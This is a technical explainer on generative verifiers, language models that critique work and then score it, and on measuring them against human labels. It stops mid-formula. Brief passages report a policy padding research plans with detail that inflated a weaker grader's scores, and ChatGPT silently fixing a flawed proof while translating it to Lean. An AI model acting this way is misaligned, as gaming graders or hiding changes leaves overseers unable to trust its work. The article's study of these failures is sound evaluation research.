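# Generative verifiers that critique and then score, and how to test them against human labels

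## Scoring work that has no answer key

A generative verifier is a language model that writes a short critique of a piece of work, such as a summary of a scientific paper, and then scores it. Developers use these scores to compare models, to reward a model during training, and to pick the best of several outputs. They use generative verifiers mostly when they have no firmer way to grade the work, such as an answer key.

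Competition problems with a numerical answer are easy to grade because a program can match the model's answer against the stored one. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, credit much of the progress on such problems to how easy the answers are to check. Programmers can likewise run code against tests. Summaries, research plans, essays and informal proofs have no equivalent check, for reasons that differ among them.

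### Why a program cannot do the grading

The obvious way to grade a summary automatically is to count the words it shares with one that a person wrote. ROUGE, a family of metrics from 0 to 1, works this way, and its variant ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected more than 35,000 short summaries that researchers had written of papers they cited. When different researchers had summarised the same paper, Lyu and Ke scored their summaries against each other. The average ROUGE-2 was about 0.07, which means the researchers shared almost no phrasing. The best language model in the comparison scored nearly as high, at 0.06, and on METEOR, another word-overlap metric, one model's summaries scored higher than the researchers' own. These metrics are a poor stand-in for quality. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) points to a similar mismatch, in which people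 clearly preferred summaries from GPT-3 to those from earlier, specially trained models, but ROUGE ranked them the other way round.

A research plan can be tested by carrying it out, but Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) describe that test as slow and expensive in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They add that in medicine, where nobody has a faithful simulator, trying out flawed plans also raises ethical problems. Essays have no equivalent test, and Xiao and Zhu (2025) note in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* that formal checkers do not suit tasks such as writing an essay or planning a trip, because the reasoning involved does not fit rigid rules.

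Informal proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose, can be checked by asking a language model to translate them into a formal language such as Lean, but this can miss errors in the original. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, but the model may fix a mistake while translating. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a Lean proof that compiled, so the check did not reveal the error in the written proof.

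The same thing happens in milder form in serious work. OpenAI recently proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and published a paper with a Lean formalisation. Bastounis and his co-authors found an estimate in the paper that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, because the two arguments differ. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but doesn't show whether each step in the paper holds, which matters to a reader who wants to learn from the paper or a teacher who has to mark it.

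When work has no answer key, somebody has to read it, and expert reading is slow. Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare research plans for 100 research goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal and had 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. The researchers could do this only once, at the end of the project. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bottleneck for competition proofs.

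In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a model judged notes on 522 customer-support cases about 15 times as fast as human annotators did. It also matched an expert auditor's labels better than the annotators did on almost every measure. This result is encouraging, but the task was much easier than judging whether a research plan is sound. The model answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the notes covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support agent had promised, and were faithful to the conversation.

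### Choosing among candidates

A *request* is the task or question given to a model (papers often say "prompt"). A *candidate* is one possible response to it. *Best-of-N* means generating N candidates for the same request and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. For example, with N = 8, a model writes eight summaries of one paper, the verifier scores all eight, and the reader sees only the highest-scoring one.

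When verifiers choose from the same set of generated answers, any difference in the result comes from the verifier. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports such a comparison with 16 candidate proofs per problem. The proofs chosen by a simple correct-or-incorrect grader earned an average of 2.48 points out of 7 from human experts. Those chosen by a more elaborate model grader averaged 4.14, and choosing by the experts' scores would have given 4.62. However, the elaborate grader had reference solutions and marking schemes, and a verifier for summaries or essays usually has less to work from.

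### A number alone, or a critique and a number

The older design is a classifier. It is a language model with an added component that outputs a single number between 0 and 1, and no text. Developers train it on examples labelled correct and incorrect, so that the number estimates the probability that the candidate is correct.

A prompted judge is an ordinary language model instructed to evaluate work, with no extra training. *PaperGym* (2026), for example, prompts a model to compare three research plans. The model first reasons critically about their strengths and weaknesses, then ranks them on each of five criteria, and finally gives each plan an overall score from 1 to 10.

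A trained generative verifier also writes a critique before it scores, but its developers have trained it to do this, using examples of critiques and verdicts or rewarding verdicts that match known labels. *EnGRICH* (2026) adds human critiques to this training. The term "generative verifier" also covers the prompted judge, since it too reaches its verdict by generating text. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a general shift from prompting strong models to training models specifically to evaluate.

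An example in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) shows how a written critique can help a verifier score a solution correctly. A word problem gives the price of two streaming services as $10 a month *each*, with 20% off for buying both. The candidate solution overlooked the word "each" and gave $8 as the price of the pair. A classifier scored this solution 0.999. A trained generative verifier worked through the solution step by step, wrote that the pair should cost $20 before the discount and $16 after, and gave a score of 0.0015. The researchers picked this single example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a critique corrects the score.

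For a paper summary, the output of such a verifier might look like this invented critique:

> The summary gets the main result right: patients on the new drug slept about 40 minutes longer. It then claims that the effect lasted a year. The trial ran for twelve weeks, and the paper reports nothing beyond that. A reader would come away with too high an opinion of the evidence. Score: 0.2

With a cutoff of 0.5, the user would reject this summary, which scored 0.2. The critique also gives the user a reason to check in the paper how long the trial ran, which the score alone would not.

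### Why the verifier needs human labels

A verifier's critique can read well and still be wrong. When an answer key exists, researchers can run the verifier on problems with known answers and count its mistakes. Without a key, they use the verifier because they have no other way to check the work, so they have no other way to check the verifier either. A summary it wrongly accepts gets a fluent critique and a high score, just as a good summary does. Asking the verifier to look again or state its confidence doesn't solve this, because those answers come from the same verifier and may be wrong too.

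Mahdavi and colleagues had one model judge the same set of competition proofs under different prompts and compared its verdicts with human grades. Under a general-purpose prompt, only 18% of the proofs the model accepted were correct according to the human graders. Under a prompt that other researchers had written specifically for proofs, 58% were. Without the human grades, they could have seen that the model accepted more proofs under the general-purpose prompt, but not how many of the accepted proofs were wrong.

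Training can hide the problem further. Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Later plans contained superfluous detail that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores, and the researchers kept the version from step 100. They detected the divergence by using a stronger model, but as they point out, a developer working at the frontier doesn't have one. Even where a stronger model exists, it is also a verifier, and someone has to establish that its scores can be trusted.

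At some point, people have to judge a sample of the work themselves, and they make mistakes too. When two annotators graded the proofs in Ospanov and colleagues' benchmark on a scale from 0 to 7, they gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Error rates measured against human labels therefore describe agreement with the labellers, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) stresses, and describe correctness only to the extent that the labellers were right. For a question like "is this summary acceptable?", though, the judgement of careful readers is close to what the evaluation is meant to measure.

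### Two meanings of "calibration"

People often call this comparison with human labels "calibrating" the verifier, which causes confusion because the word has two meanings. The first is measuring how well the verifier's verdicts agree with human ones, and perhaps adjusting the prompt or the cut-off to improve agreement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in roughly this way. Its "calibration dataset" is a set of responses that both humans and the model have judged, used to estimate the model's error rates.

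The second meaning comes from forecasting and treats scores as probabilities. A verifier has *probability calibration* if humans accept about 80% of the candidates it scores at 0.8, and likewise for every other score. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the share of items that turn out to be right. *LatentWeave* (2026) reports the two properties separately for four verifiers. Its correctness verifier matched the reference judgements on 91% of items, with an expected calibration error of 0.06. Its completeness verifier matched on 75%, with a calibration error of 0.13.

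In those figures the better verifier is better on both measures, but a verifier can do perfectly on one and badly on the other. If half the summaries in a set are acceptable, a verifier that scores every one at 0.5 has perfectly calibrated probabilities but is useless for choosing between them. Another verifier might score every acceptable summary at 0.6 and every unacceptable one at 0.4. With a cut-off at 0.5 it agrees with the humans every time, but its scores are poor probabilities, because all of the summaries it scores at 0.6 are acceptable, rather than 60% of them.

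### A verifier for paper summaries

Suppose a team wants to use a verifier to accept or reject summaries of scientific papers and needs to estimate the verifier's error rates. Human readers label summaries until they have 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable ones. The verifier then judges all 200 without access to the labels.

| | Humans: acceptable | Humans: unacceptable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verifier accepts | 90 | 30 |
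| Verifier rejects | 10 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The *true-accept rate* is the share of acceptable candidates that the verifier accepts, here 90/100, or 0.90. The *false-accept rate* is the share of unacceptable candidates that it accepts, here 30/100, or 0.30. Medical statisticians call the true-accept rate sensitivity. In place of the false-accept rate, they use specificity, the share of unacceptable candidates that the verifier rejects, here 1 − 0.30, or 0.70.

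Each rate uses only one column of the table, so it doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad summaries. This matters because the team chose to collect equal numbers of each, and real batches will rarely have that mix. Other figures from the table do depend on it. The verifier agrees with the humans on 160 of the 200 summaries (80%), and 90 of the 120 summaries it accepts are acceptable (75%). With a smaller share of good summaries, both figures would drop, even if the verifier treated each kind of summary as before.

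The team now runs the verifier on a new batch of summaries that nobody has labelled, and it accepts 48% of them. That 48% includes some bad summaries and excludes some good ones that the verifier rejected, so it may differ from the share that the human readers would have accepted. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the accepted share is an unbiased estimate of the truly acceptable share only if the judge makes no errors.

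## How the critique is written and turned into a score

The prompt for a generative verifier of paper summaries contains the request, the candidate summary and, if possible, the paper itself. It also lists the criteria, such as whether the summary gives the main result correctly and whether the paper supports every claim in the summary. It ends with an instruction to assess the summary against those criteria and then score it.

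The model writes the critique one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The next calculation takes in the whole text so far, including the unfinished critique. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same summary can produce different critiques. For example, only one of them might mention that a trial lasted just twelve weeks.

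The model writes the critique before the score so that the critique can influence the score. Once it has written that a claim is unsupported, it is more likely to generate a low score as the next token. If it had to give the score first, it could use the critique only to explain that score.

The simplest way to get the score is to take the number the model writes. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of models that score outputs, gives the example "The score of this response is 3 out of 5" for a single candidate. When the prompt contains two candidates, the verdict can be a comparison, such as "Response 1 is better than Response 2".

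In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic model comments on a summary under several criteria, writes a score from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. A second model then revises the summary. The researchers train the critic against the scores of a separate, already trained scoring model instead of an answer key, so the critic learns to agree with that model even where human readers would not.

A written score also doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose a model gives one summary a 4 with probability 0.9, and another a 4 with probability 0.4 and a 3 with probability 0.35. It will often write "4" for both, so researchers have looked for ways to get a finer score from the model.

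### Critiques that end in Yes or No

Zhang and colleagues, whose verifier caught the error about the two streaming services, used the probability of a single word as the score. The simplest version of their method has no critique. The prompt contains a maths problem, a candidate solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model to answer "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for incorrect ones. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token. Solutions with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 would both most likely get a "Yes", but the second ranks higher.

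In the version with critiques, the prompt says "Let's verify step by step." The model checks the solution line by line, then answers the same yes-or-no question. The score is still the probability of "Yes", but the model now calculates it with the critique in its context. As with any language model, training raises the probability of each next token in the examples, so the model learns to write the critique and the verdict together. The researchers also mixed in examples of correct solutions, which improved the verifier, although too many made it worse.

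One critique may contain a mistake, so the researchers had the verifier write several for the same solution and averaged the scores. With K critiques, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{problem},\ \text{solution},\ \text{critique}_i)$$

They used K = 32 in most experiments. They call this majority voting, but it averages probabilities and does not count verdicts.

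Suppose a verifier writes three critiques of a summary that exaggerates a trial's length. Two of them mention the error and lead to probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10 for "Yes". The third doesn't mention it and leads to 0.90. The average is 0.35, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the user rejects the summary. If the verifier had written only the third critique, the user would have accepted the summary.

The averages can be close. In one of the paper's examples, a candidate solution had a mistake in simplifying the equation of a line. The comparison classifier scored the solution 0.827. The critique printed in the paper identified the mistake, but the average score over 32 critiques was 0.438, which suggests that many of the others missed it.

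### Where the training critiques came from

To train the verifier, Zhang and colleagues needed many critiques with correct verdicts. For the grade-school maths problems, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, write them. Simply asking the model to check each solution and keeping the critiques that reached the right verdict would let through many poor ones, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

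The researchers therefore also gave the model a *reference solution*, another model-written solution that had reached the correct final answer. The model could find the faulty step more easily by comparing the two solutions. The researchers then discarded critiques with wrong verdicts. The verifier never saw the reference solutions, in training or in use, because it would not have one for a new problem. Verifiers trained on critiques written with a reference solution performed significantly better than those trained on critiques written without one. Training on several critiques per solution also helped.

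The labels "correct" and "incorrect" came from a program that compared each solution's final answer with the stored answer. The program sometimes rejected a right answer, and it accepted solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. To reduce the effect of these errors, the researchers kept critiques only for solutions where more than half of the critiques agreed with the program.

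This method depends on an answer key to label the solutions, choose the reference solutions and filter the critiques. To train a verifier for summaries this way, a team would need people to supply the labels. Those people could also write down their reasons, which might help a model write better critiques, as the reference solutions did.

### Results with and without critiques

Zhang and colleagues tested their verifiers mainly by best-of-N, in which a verifier chooses among N solutions to the same problem. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the test problems with one attempt at each. With 16 attempts and a trained verifier choosing among them, it solved 93.4%. The verifier was Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, which wrote 32 critiques of every solution.

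The researchers also tested verifiers on problems harder than those in their training data. A verifier trained only on grade-school problems raised the share of problems solved on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%. On college mathematics questions, the share solved was 47.6% without a verifier, 53.0% with the classifier and 56.1% with the critique-writing verifier.

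Scoring answers by the probability of "Yes", without critiques, worked about as well as the classifier or slightly better. Adding critiques helped more, especially on sorting words alphabetically and joining their last letters, two simple tasks for which a program could write flawless training critiques. On these tasks, best-of-N with the resulting verifier solved 45.3% of the problems, compared with 5% without a verifier, and came close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved.

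This comparison slightly favors the verifier with critiques, because it judged each solution 32 times, while the verifier without critiques judged each solution once. But the extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. On the college mathematics questions, even one critique per solution could be enough to beat the classifier.

Training also mattered. When the researchers prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro to judge solutions, with 32 critiques for each, it chose less well than the smaller Gemma models they had trained to do this.

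Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, apply a similar design to code. Their critic writes a short diagnosis of a program and then a verdict, and the score is the probability of "pass" in the verdict. They trained the critic alongside the model that wrote the programs, so that it learned from that model's current mistakes. The trained critic's expected calibration error was 0.061, compared with 0.108 for a model that gave only a number and 0.213 for a prompted but untrained critic. The trained critic differed from the other two in more than its written diagnosis, so these figures don't isolate the effect of writing one. Cao and He also needed tests that could run each program, and they point out that work such as documentation would need another source of labels.

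### A separate scoring head

The last component of a language model, its *head*, turns the model's internal calculations into probabilities for the next token. A traditional *reward model* scores outputs so that developers can train another model on the scores. They build it by replacing a language model's head with one that outputs a single number, so the model can no longer write text.

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) kept both heads in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. The language head writes a critique, and then the scoring head produces a number from the request, the candidate and the critique. This number can be any size and doesn't correspond to a word such as "Yes".

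The scoring head learns from pairs of candidates for the same request, one preferred to the other. Write x for the request, y⁺ and y⁻ for the preferred and rejected candidates, c⁺ and c⁻ for their critiques, and r for the score. Training reduces the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+, c^+) - r(x, y^-, c^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred candidate scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1, σ is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the penalty is 1.31. Training therefore pushes the preferred candidate's score above the other's.

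The penalty depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same penalty as 2 and 1. A scoring head trained this way can rank candidates, but its training doesn't set 0.5 or any other number as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable work. A team that wants to accept or reject individual summaries has to use human labels to find the cut-off.

Ankner and colleagues trained their models in three steps. They first had a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, write critiques of the candidates, and fine-tuned a smaller model to imitate those critiques. They then had the smaller model write its own critiques of the same candidates. Finally, they trained the scoring head on these new critiques, while continuing to train the language head so that it could still write critiques.

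The second step trains the scoring head on the smaller model's critiques because those are the only ones it receives in use. The larger model's critiques were probably better, but when the researchers skipped this step and trained the scoring head on them, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.6 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 3.0 points for one with 70 billion. RewardBench is a set of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be preferred.

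With all three steps, the critique-writing models beat traditional reward models of the same size on RewardBench by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. So for the 8-billion-parameter model, the mismatch in critiques was enough to eliminate the entire advantage.

The gains in best-of-N were smaller. The researchers generated 16 responses to each of 500 requests, picked one with each reward model, and compared the picks with responses from a stronger model. Picks made with critiques won more often, by 1.84 points with the smaller reward model and 0.89 points with the larger one. Llama 3.1 405B judged the comparisons and had also supplied the preferences and critiques for training, so the gains may partly reflect better agreement with that model.

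*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* uses the model's own critiques instead of a larger model's. The method filters these critiques for quality, then trains the model to write critiques and predict scores at the same time.

### Critiques based on human reasons

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also used two heads, but started from human judgements of models' answers to questions about images and videos. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking the answers and writing down their reasons, which produced over 120,000 ranked pairs.

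The annotators' reasons were accurate but short, and training on them directly helped only a little. So the researchers had GPT-4o expand each one into a fuller critique, with strict instructions not to add new claims. They then trained the language head to write such critiques and the scoring head to score answers with these critiques included in the input.

They tested the result on 170 pairs of answers. The strictest measure was the share of questions for which the model ordered every pair of answers correctly:

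| Version | All pairs correct |
|---|---:|
| Scoring head only, no critiques | 50% |
| Trained on the annotators' short reasons | 57% |
| Trained on the expanded reasons | 67% |
| Same, but given human critiques during the test | 87% |

The pairs came from only about 50 questions, so a handful of questions can shift these figures by several points. The jump from 67% to 87% is still large, and the researchers take it as evidence of how much depends on the quality of the critique. Part of the jump may come from a mismatch between training and use, because the scoring head was trained on critiques based on human reasons but normally received the model's own critiques. The same mismatch hurt Ankner and colleagues' models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not report a version trained on the model's own critiques, which would show how large the effect is.

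A team that checks summaries benefits from collecting reasons along with labels. A reader can write a note such as "summary claims a year, trial ran twelve weeks" in a few seconds, and a model can expand it into a training example.

### Expected scores

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, get finer scores from an ordinary language model without training it. They mostly apply their method to *agents*, models that carry out multi-step tasks such as fixing a program. A candidate here is the record of an agent's whole attempt.

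The prompt describes the task and one criterion, and includes two attempts, A and B. The model must analyse each attempt carefully and then score both for correctness on a 20-level scale, from incorrect through borderline to correct. It writes the levels as letters instead of numbers, so that each level is a single token with its own probability.

A standard judge would keep only the most probable score. Kwok and colleagues calculate the *expected score*, which is the average of all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Here is an invented example with two summaries and a scale from 1 to 5:

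| Score | Probability for summary A | Probability for summary B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Expected score** | **4.20** | **3.75** |

The most probable score is 4 for both summaries, so a standard judge would score them equally. The expected score for A is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.20. For B it is 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.75, so A ranks higher.

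The full method repeats this calculation K times, each time with a new analysis, for each of C criteria. The final score is the average:

$$R = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,\,k} E_{c,k}, \qquad E_{c,k} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} P_{c,k}(g)\, s_g$$

R is the final score of an attempt, and E is the attempt's expected score for criterion c in repeat k, calculated as in the table. G is the number of score tokens, P is the probability of token g, and s is the number that g stands for. With two criteria and two repeats, a summary might get expected scores of 4.2 and 4.0 for accuracy and 3.4 and 3.6 for coverage, which average to 3.8.

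The prompt contains two attempts, so the score of one may depend on which other attempt it appears with. The formula does not include this dependence.

### What each kind of refinement adds

Kwok and colleagues measured the effect of all three settings on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Hidden tests determine whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers paired successful and failed attempts at the same task and counted how often the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the successful one higher.

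| Setting | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Score tokens used (G) | 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repeats (K) | 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Criteria (C) | 1 to 3 | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three gains overlap and can't be added together, since the highest accuracy in any of these runs was 78.3%.

Using more score tokens gives the model no new information about the attempts. It preserves differences that rounding to a single score would remove. With one evaluation per attempt, the standard judge gave the same score to both attempts in 26.7% of comparisons, and the expected score produced no ties. (A tie leaves best-of-N with no basis for choosing.)

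However, breaking a tie does not always mean breaking it correctly. In one case, two attempts had both sped up a slow database query, but only one had properly checked that the new query gave the same output. The researchers scored this pair 100 times:

| Method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most probable score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
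| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The standard judge never preferred the wrong attempt, but it tied in 88 of 100 runs. Settling those ties by coin toss would have produced the right choice about 56 times in 100. The expected score produced the right choice 69 or 77 times, and the wrong one in the remaining runs. A user who would rather send close cases to a human may prefer to treat small differences in the expected score as ties.

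Splitting the judgement into criteria helps because a broad question such as "is this attempt correct?" covers several things, and the model may focus on whichever stands out most. Kwok and colleagues asked separately whether an attempt met all the requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of signs of failure. For a paper summary, the questions might be whether its claims match the paper and whether it covers the main result.

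Repeating the critique reduces random variation but doesn't remove errors that the critiques share. Whether repeats help seems to depend on the task. They helped Zhang and colleagues on maths problems, where even two critiques beat one. Ankner and colleagues averaged scores over up to 16 critiques and found a gain only on reasoning questions. The gain was at most 0.7 points and was consistent only for responses of one or two sentences. They found no gain in best-of-N. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that averaging made results worse, which they attribute to an occasional inaccurate critique. A team that judges summaries should test repeats on its own labelled examples before generating 16 or 32 critiques per summary.

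Terminal-Bench uses hidden tests, so these results come from tasks that can be checked automatically. Kwok and colleagues also report one comparison with human ratings, for videos of robots carrying out tasks. When they replaced an existing scoring model's single score with the expected score, averaged over eight repeats, its average distance from the human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72. This is encouraging for work that only people can judge, although judging a robot's progress is quite different from checking a summary against a paper.

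### From scores to a choice

Kwok and colleagues choose among several attempts by comparing them in pairs. They rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and give attempt i a share σ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) of a win over attempt j, with the same function σ as before. In the example with two summaries, the rescaled scores are 0.80 and 0.69, so A gets about 0.53 of a win and B gets 0.47. Because the rescaled scores can differ by at most 1, no attempt gets more than 0.73 of a win in a single comparison. These shares are useful for adding up results, but they aren't calibrated probabilities that one attempt is better.

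Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, since 20 attempts make 190 pairs. To reduce the number of comparisons, the researchers first arrange the attempts in a random circle and compare neighbours. Each attempt appears once as A and once as B, which evens out any bias the model has toward one position. The attempts that do best become *pivots*, and every other attempt is then compared only with the pivots.

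In a test with 20 attempts per task, picking an attempt at random solved 52.6% of the tasks. Comparing all pairs raised this to 67.4% and took 13,111 comparisons over the whole benchmark. Using a single pivot kept most of that gain, solving 65.8% with 2,570 comparisons, about a fifth as many.

Stronger agents have less to gain from a verifier. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with one attempt each, and 86.5% when it made five attempts and the verifier chose one. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so the real one achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement.

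### Models that hide their probabilities

All of these methods except the written score need access to a model's internal calculations or at least its token probabilities. The companies behind some of the strongest models don't provide either. Users of GPT-5.5, for example, received only the text.

Kwok and colleagues got around this by using two models. GPT-5.5 analysed both attempts and wrote out its reasoning. They gave this reasoning, the task and the attempts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and calculated the expected score from Gemini's probabilities. With one evaluation, this method ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% when they used the scores that GPT-5.5 wrote itself. With 16 evaluations, the gap narrowed to 81.2% against 79.1%, because averaging had broken many of the ties between GPT-5.5's scores.

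Some of the improvement may come from having a second model look at the attempts, not only from the finer scores. Because the critique and the score come from different models, a team that uses this arrangement has to check the two models together against human labels. Error rates measured for either model alone would not apply to the combination.

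## What the critique adds and whether its reasons are sound

Training a verifier to write critiques usually makes its scores more accurate, as Zhang and colleagues found on maths problems and Ankner and colleagues found on general requests. The benefit is less certain for the many teams that only prompt an existing model.

### Removing the explanation

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models judge every pair of answers to each of 650 questions, with six answers per question. They asked the judges for an explanation followed by a verdict in the main runs, and for the verdict alone in the follow-up runs. The six answers came from six models of very different ability on the easy items, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six on the hard items, making them much closer in quality.

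The researchers measured each judge's consistency by showing it every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. Six answers make 15 pairs, so a judge whose verdicts conflict on three of them has an instability of 0.2. The researchers did not compare these verdicts with human ones.

Their other measure, *weak total order violation*, is the smallest number of verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose a judge compares each pair of summaries twice, once in each order, and both times prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits all three preferences. Reversing the preference between A and C fixes this, and it counts as two changes, one for each order.

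The table shows the instability of five of the judges. Lower is better.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |

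On the easy items, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without the explanation. On the hard items, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation, while some of the strongest can do without it. The figures only partly support this, since GPT-4o mini was among the least consistent judges on the hard items but became more consistent without the explanation. And because Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons internally before it answers, the shorter prompt probably removed only its visible explanation.

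The researchers also had the judges score each answer on its own and checked whether the answer with the higher score won the direct comparison. Without explanations, the two methods agreed less often for nine of the 13 judges on the easy items, but more often for nine of the 13 on the hard items.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always preferred the longer answer, for example, would hardly ever contradict itself. Feng and colleagues found that less consistent judges made more errors on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with known preferences (the rank correlation was about 0.9). But this correlation is across different models, so it doesn't show that an explanation which makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

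A team with labelled summaries can test how the critique affects accuracy by running its verifier on the same summaries with and without the critique. With the critique, the verifier in the running example accepts 90 of 100 acceptable summaries and 30 of 100 unacceptable ones. Suppose that without it, the verifier accepted 92 and 45. Adding the critique would then reject 15 more unacceptable summaries but also two more acceptable ones, which most teams would consider worth the extra text.

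### A narrower spread of scores

Writing the critique first can be a drawback when the score comes from token probabilities, as in the expected scores of Kwok and colleagues. Suppose a model must score a summary from 1 to 5 without first writing a critique, and it is undecided, with an expected score of 3.75, as for summary B in the earlier example.

Now suppose the model writes a critique first. If it finds nothing wrong, it may assign probability 0.97 to a score of 4 and 0.03 to a 5, for an expected score of 4.03. If it mentions an unsupported claim, it may assign 0.95 to a 3 and 0.05 to a 4, for an expected score of 3.05. Either way, the expected score is almost the same as the score the model would have written, and the finer distinctions are mostly gone.

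The model's uncertainty has moved into the choice of critique. With x for the request and candidate, c for a critique and s for a score,

$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(s \mid x, c)$$

A single critique gives only one term of this sum. Averaging over several critiques recovers some of the spread, unless nearly all of them reach the same verdict. A team that tests repeated critiques on its labelled summaries should therefore include a run with no critique.

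### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A verifier that can only accept or reject will often be right by luck or because it relies on something that correlates with quality, such as length. This is less likely with maths problems, since a model rarely reaches the correct number through invalid reasoning.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judges make the correct choice but give a flawed critique. They had judges choose the better of two responses, then used a language model to compare each judge's critique with what human experts had written about the same pair. They counted a critique as flawed if it was false, or if it raised only minor points and missed the main problem. When the judge chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model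 that other researchers had trained as a judge. On maths problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare for all the models tested.

A wrong reason behind a right verdict does little immediate harm if a team only wants to accept or reject summaries like those it has already tested. It does more harm when the author uses the critique to revise the summary, or when the team starts summarising a new kind of paper. For example, a verifier that rejects short summaries may have done well only because the short ones in the test set were bad.

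### Rationale consistency

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a judge's *rationale consistency*, the share of human experts' reasons that the judge's critique also contains.

The researchers, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, took 1,000 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts said which response was better and explained why. They used GPT-5 to split the explanations into lists of separate reasons, leaving out vague remarks and repetitions. They kept only pairs with three to seven reasons (4.4 on average) and checked 93 of the lists by hand.

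Each judge had to list five reasons, the most important first, and then choose a response. Another model compared the judge's list with the human one and scored how well the reasons matched, from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match). A judge got no credit for a vague reason such as "the plot is illogical" if it didn't say where. Each reason could count only once, so one broad remark could not match several human reasons.

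For N pairs of responses, the formula is

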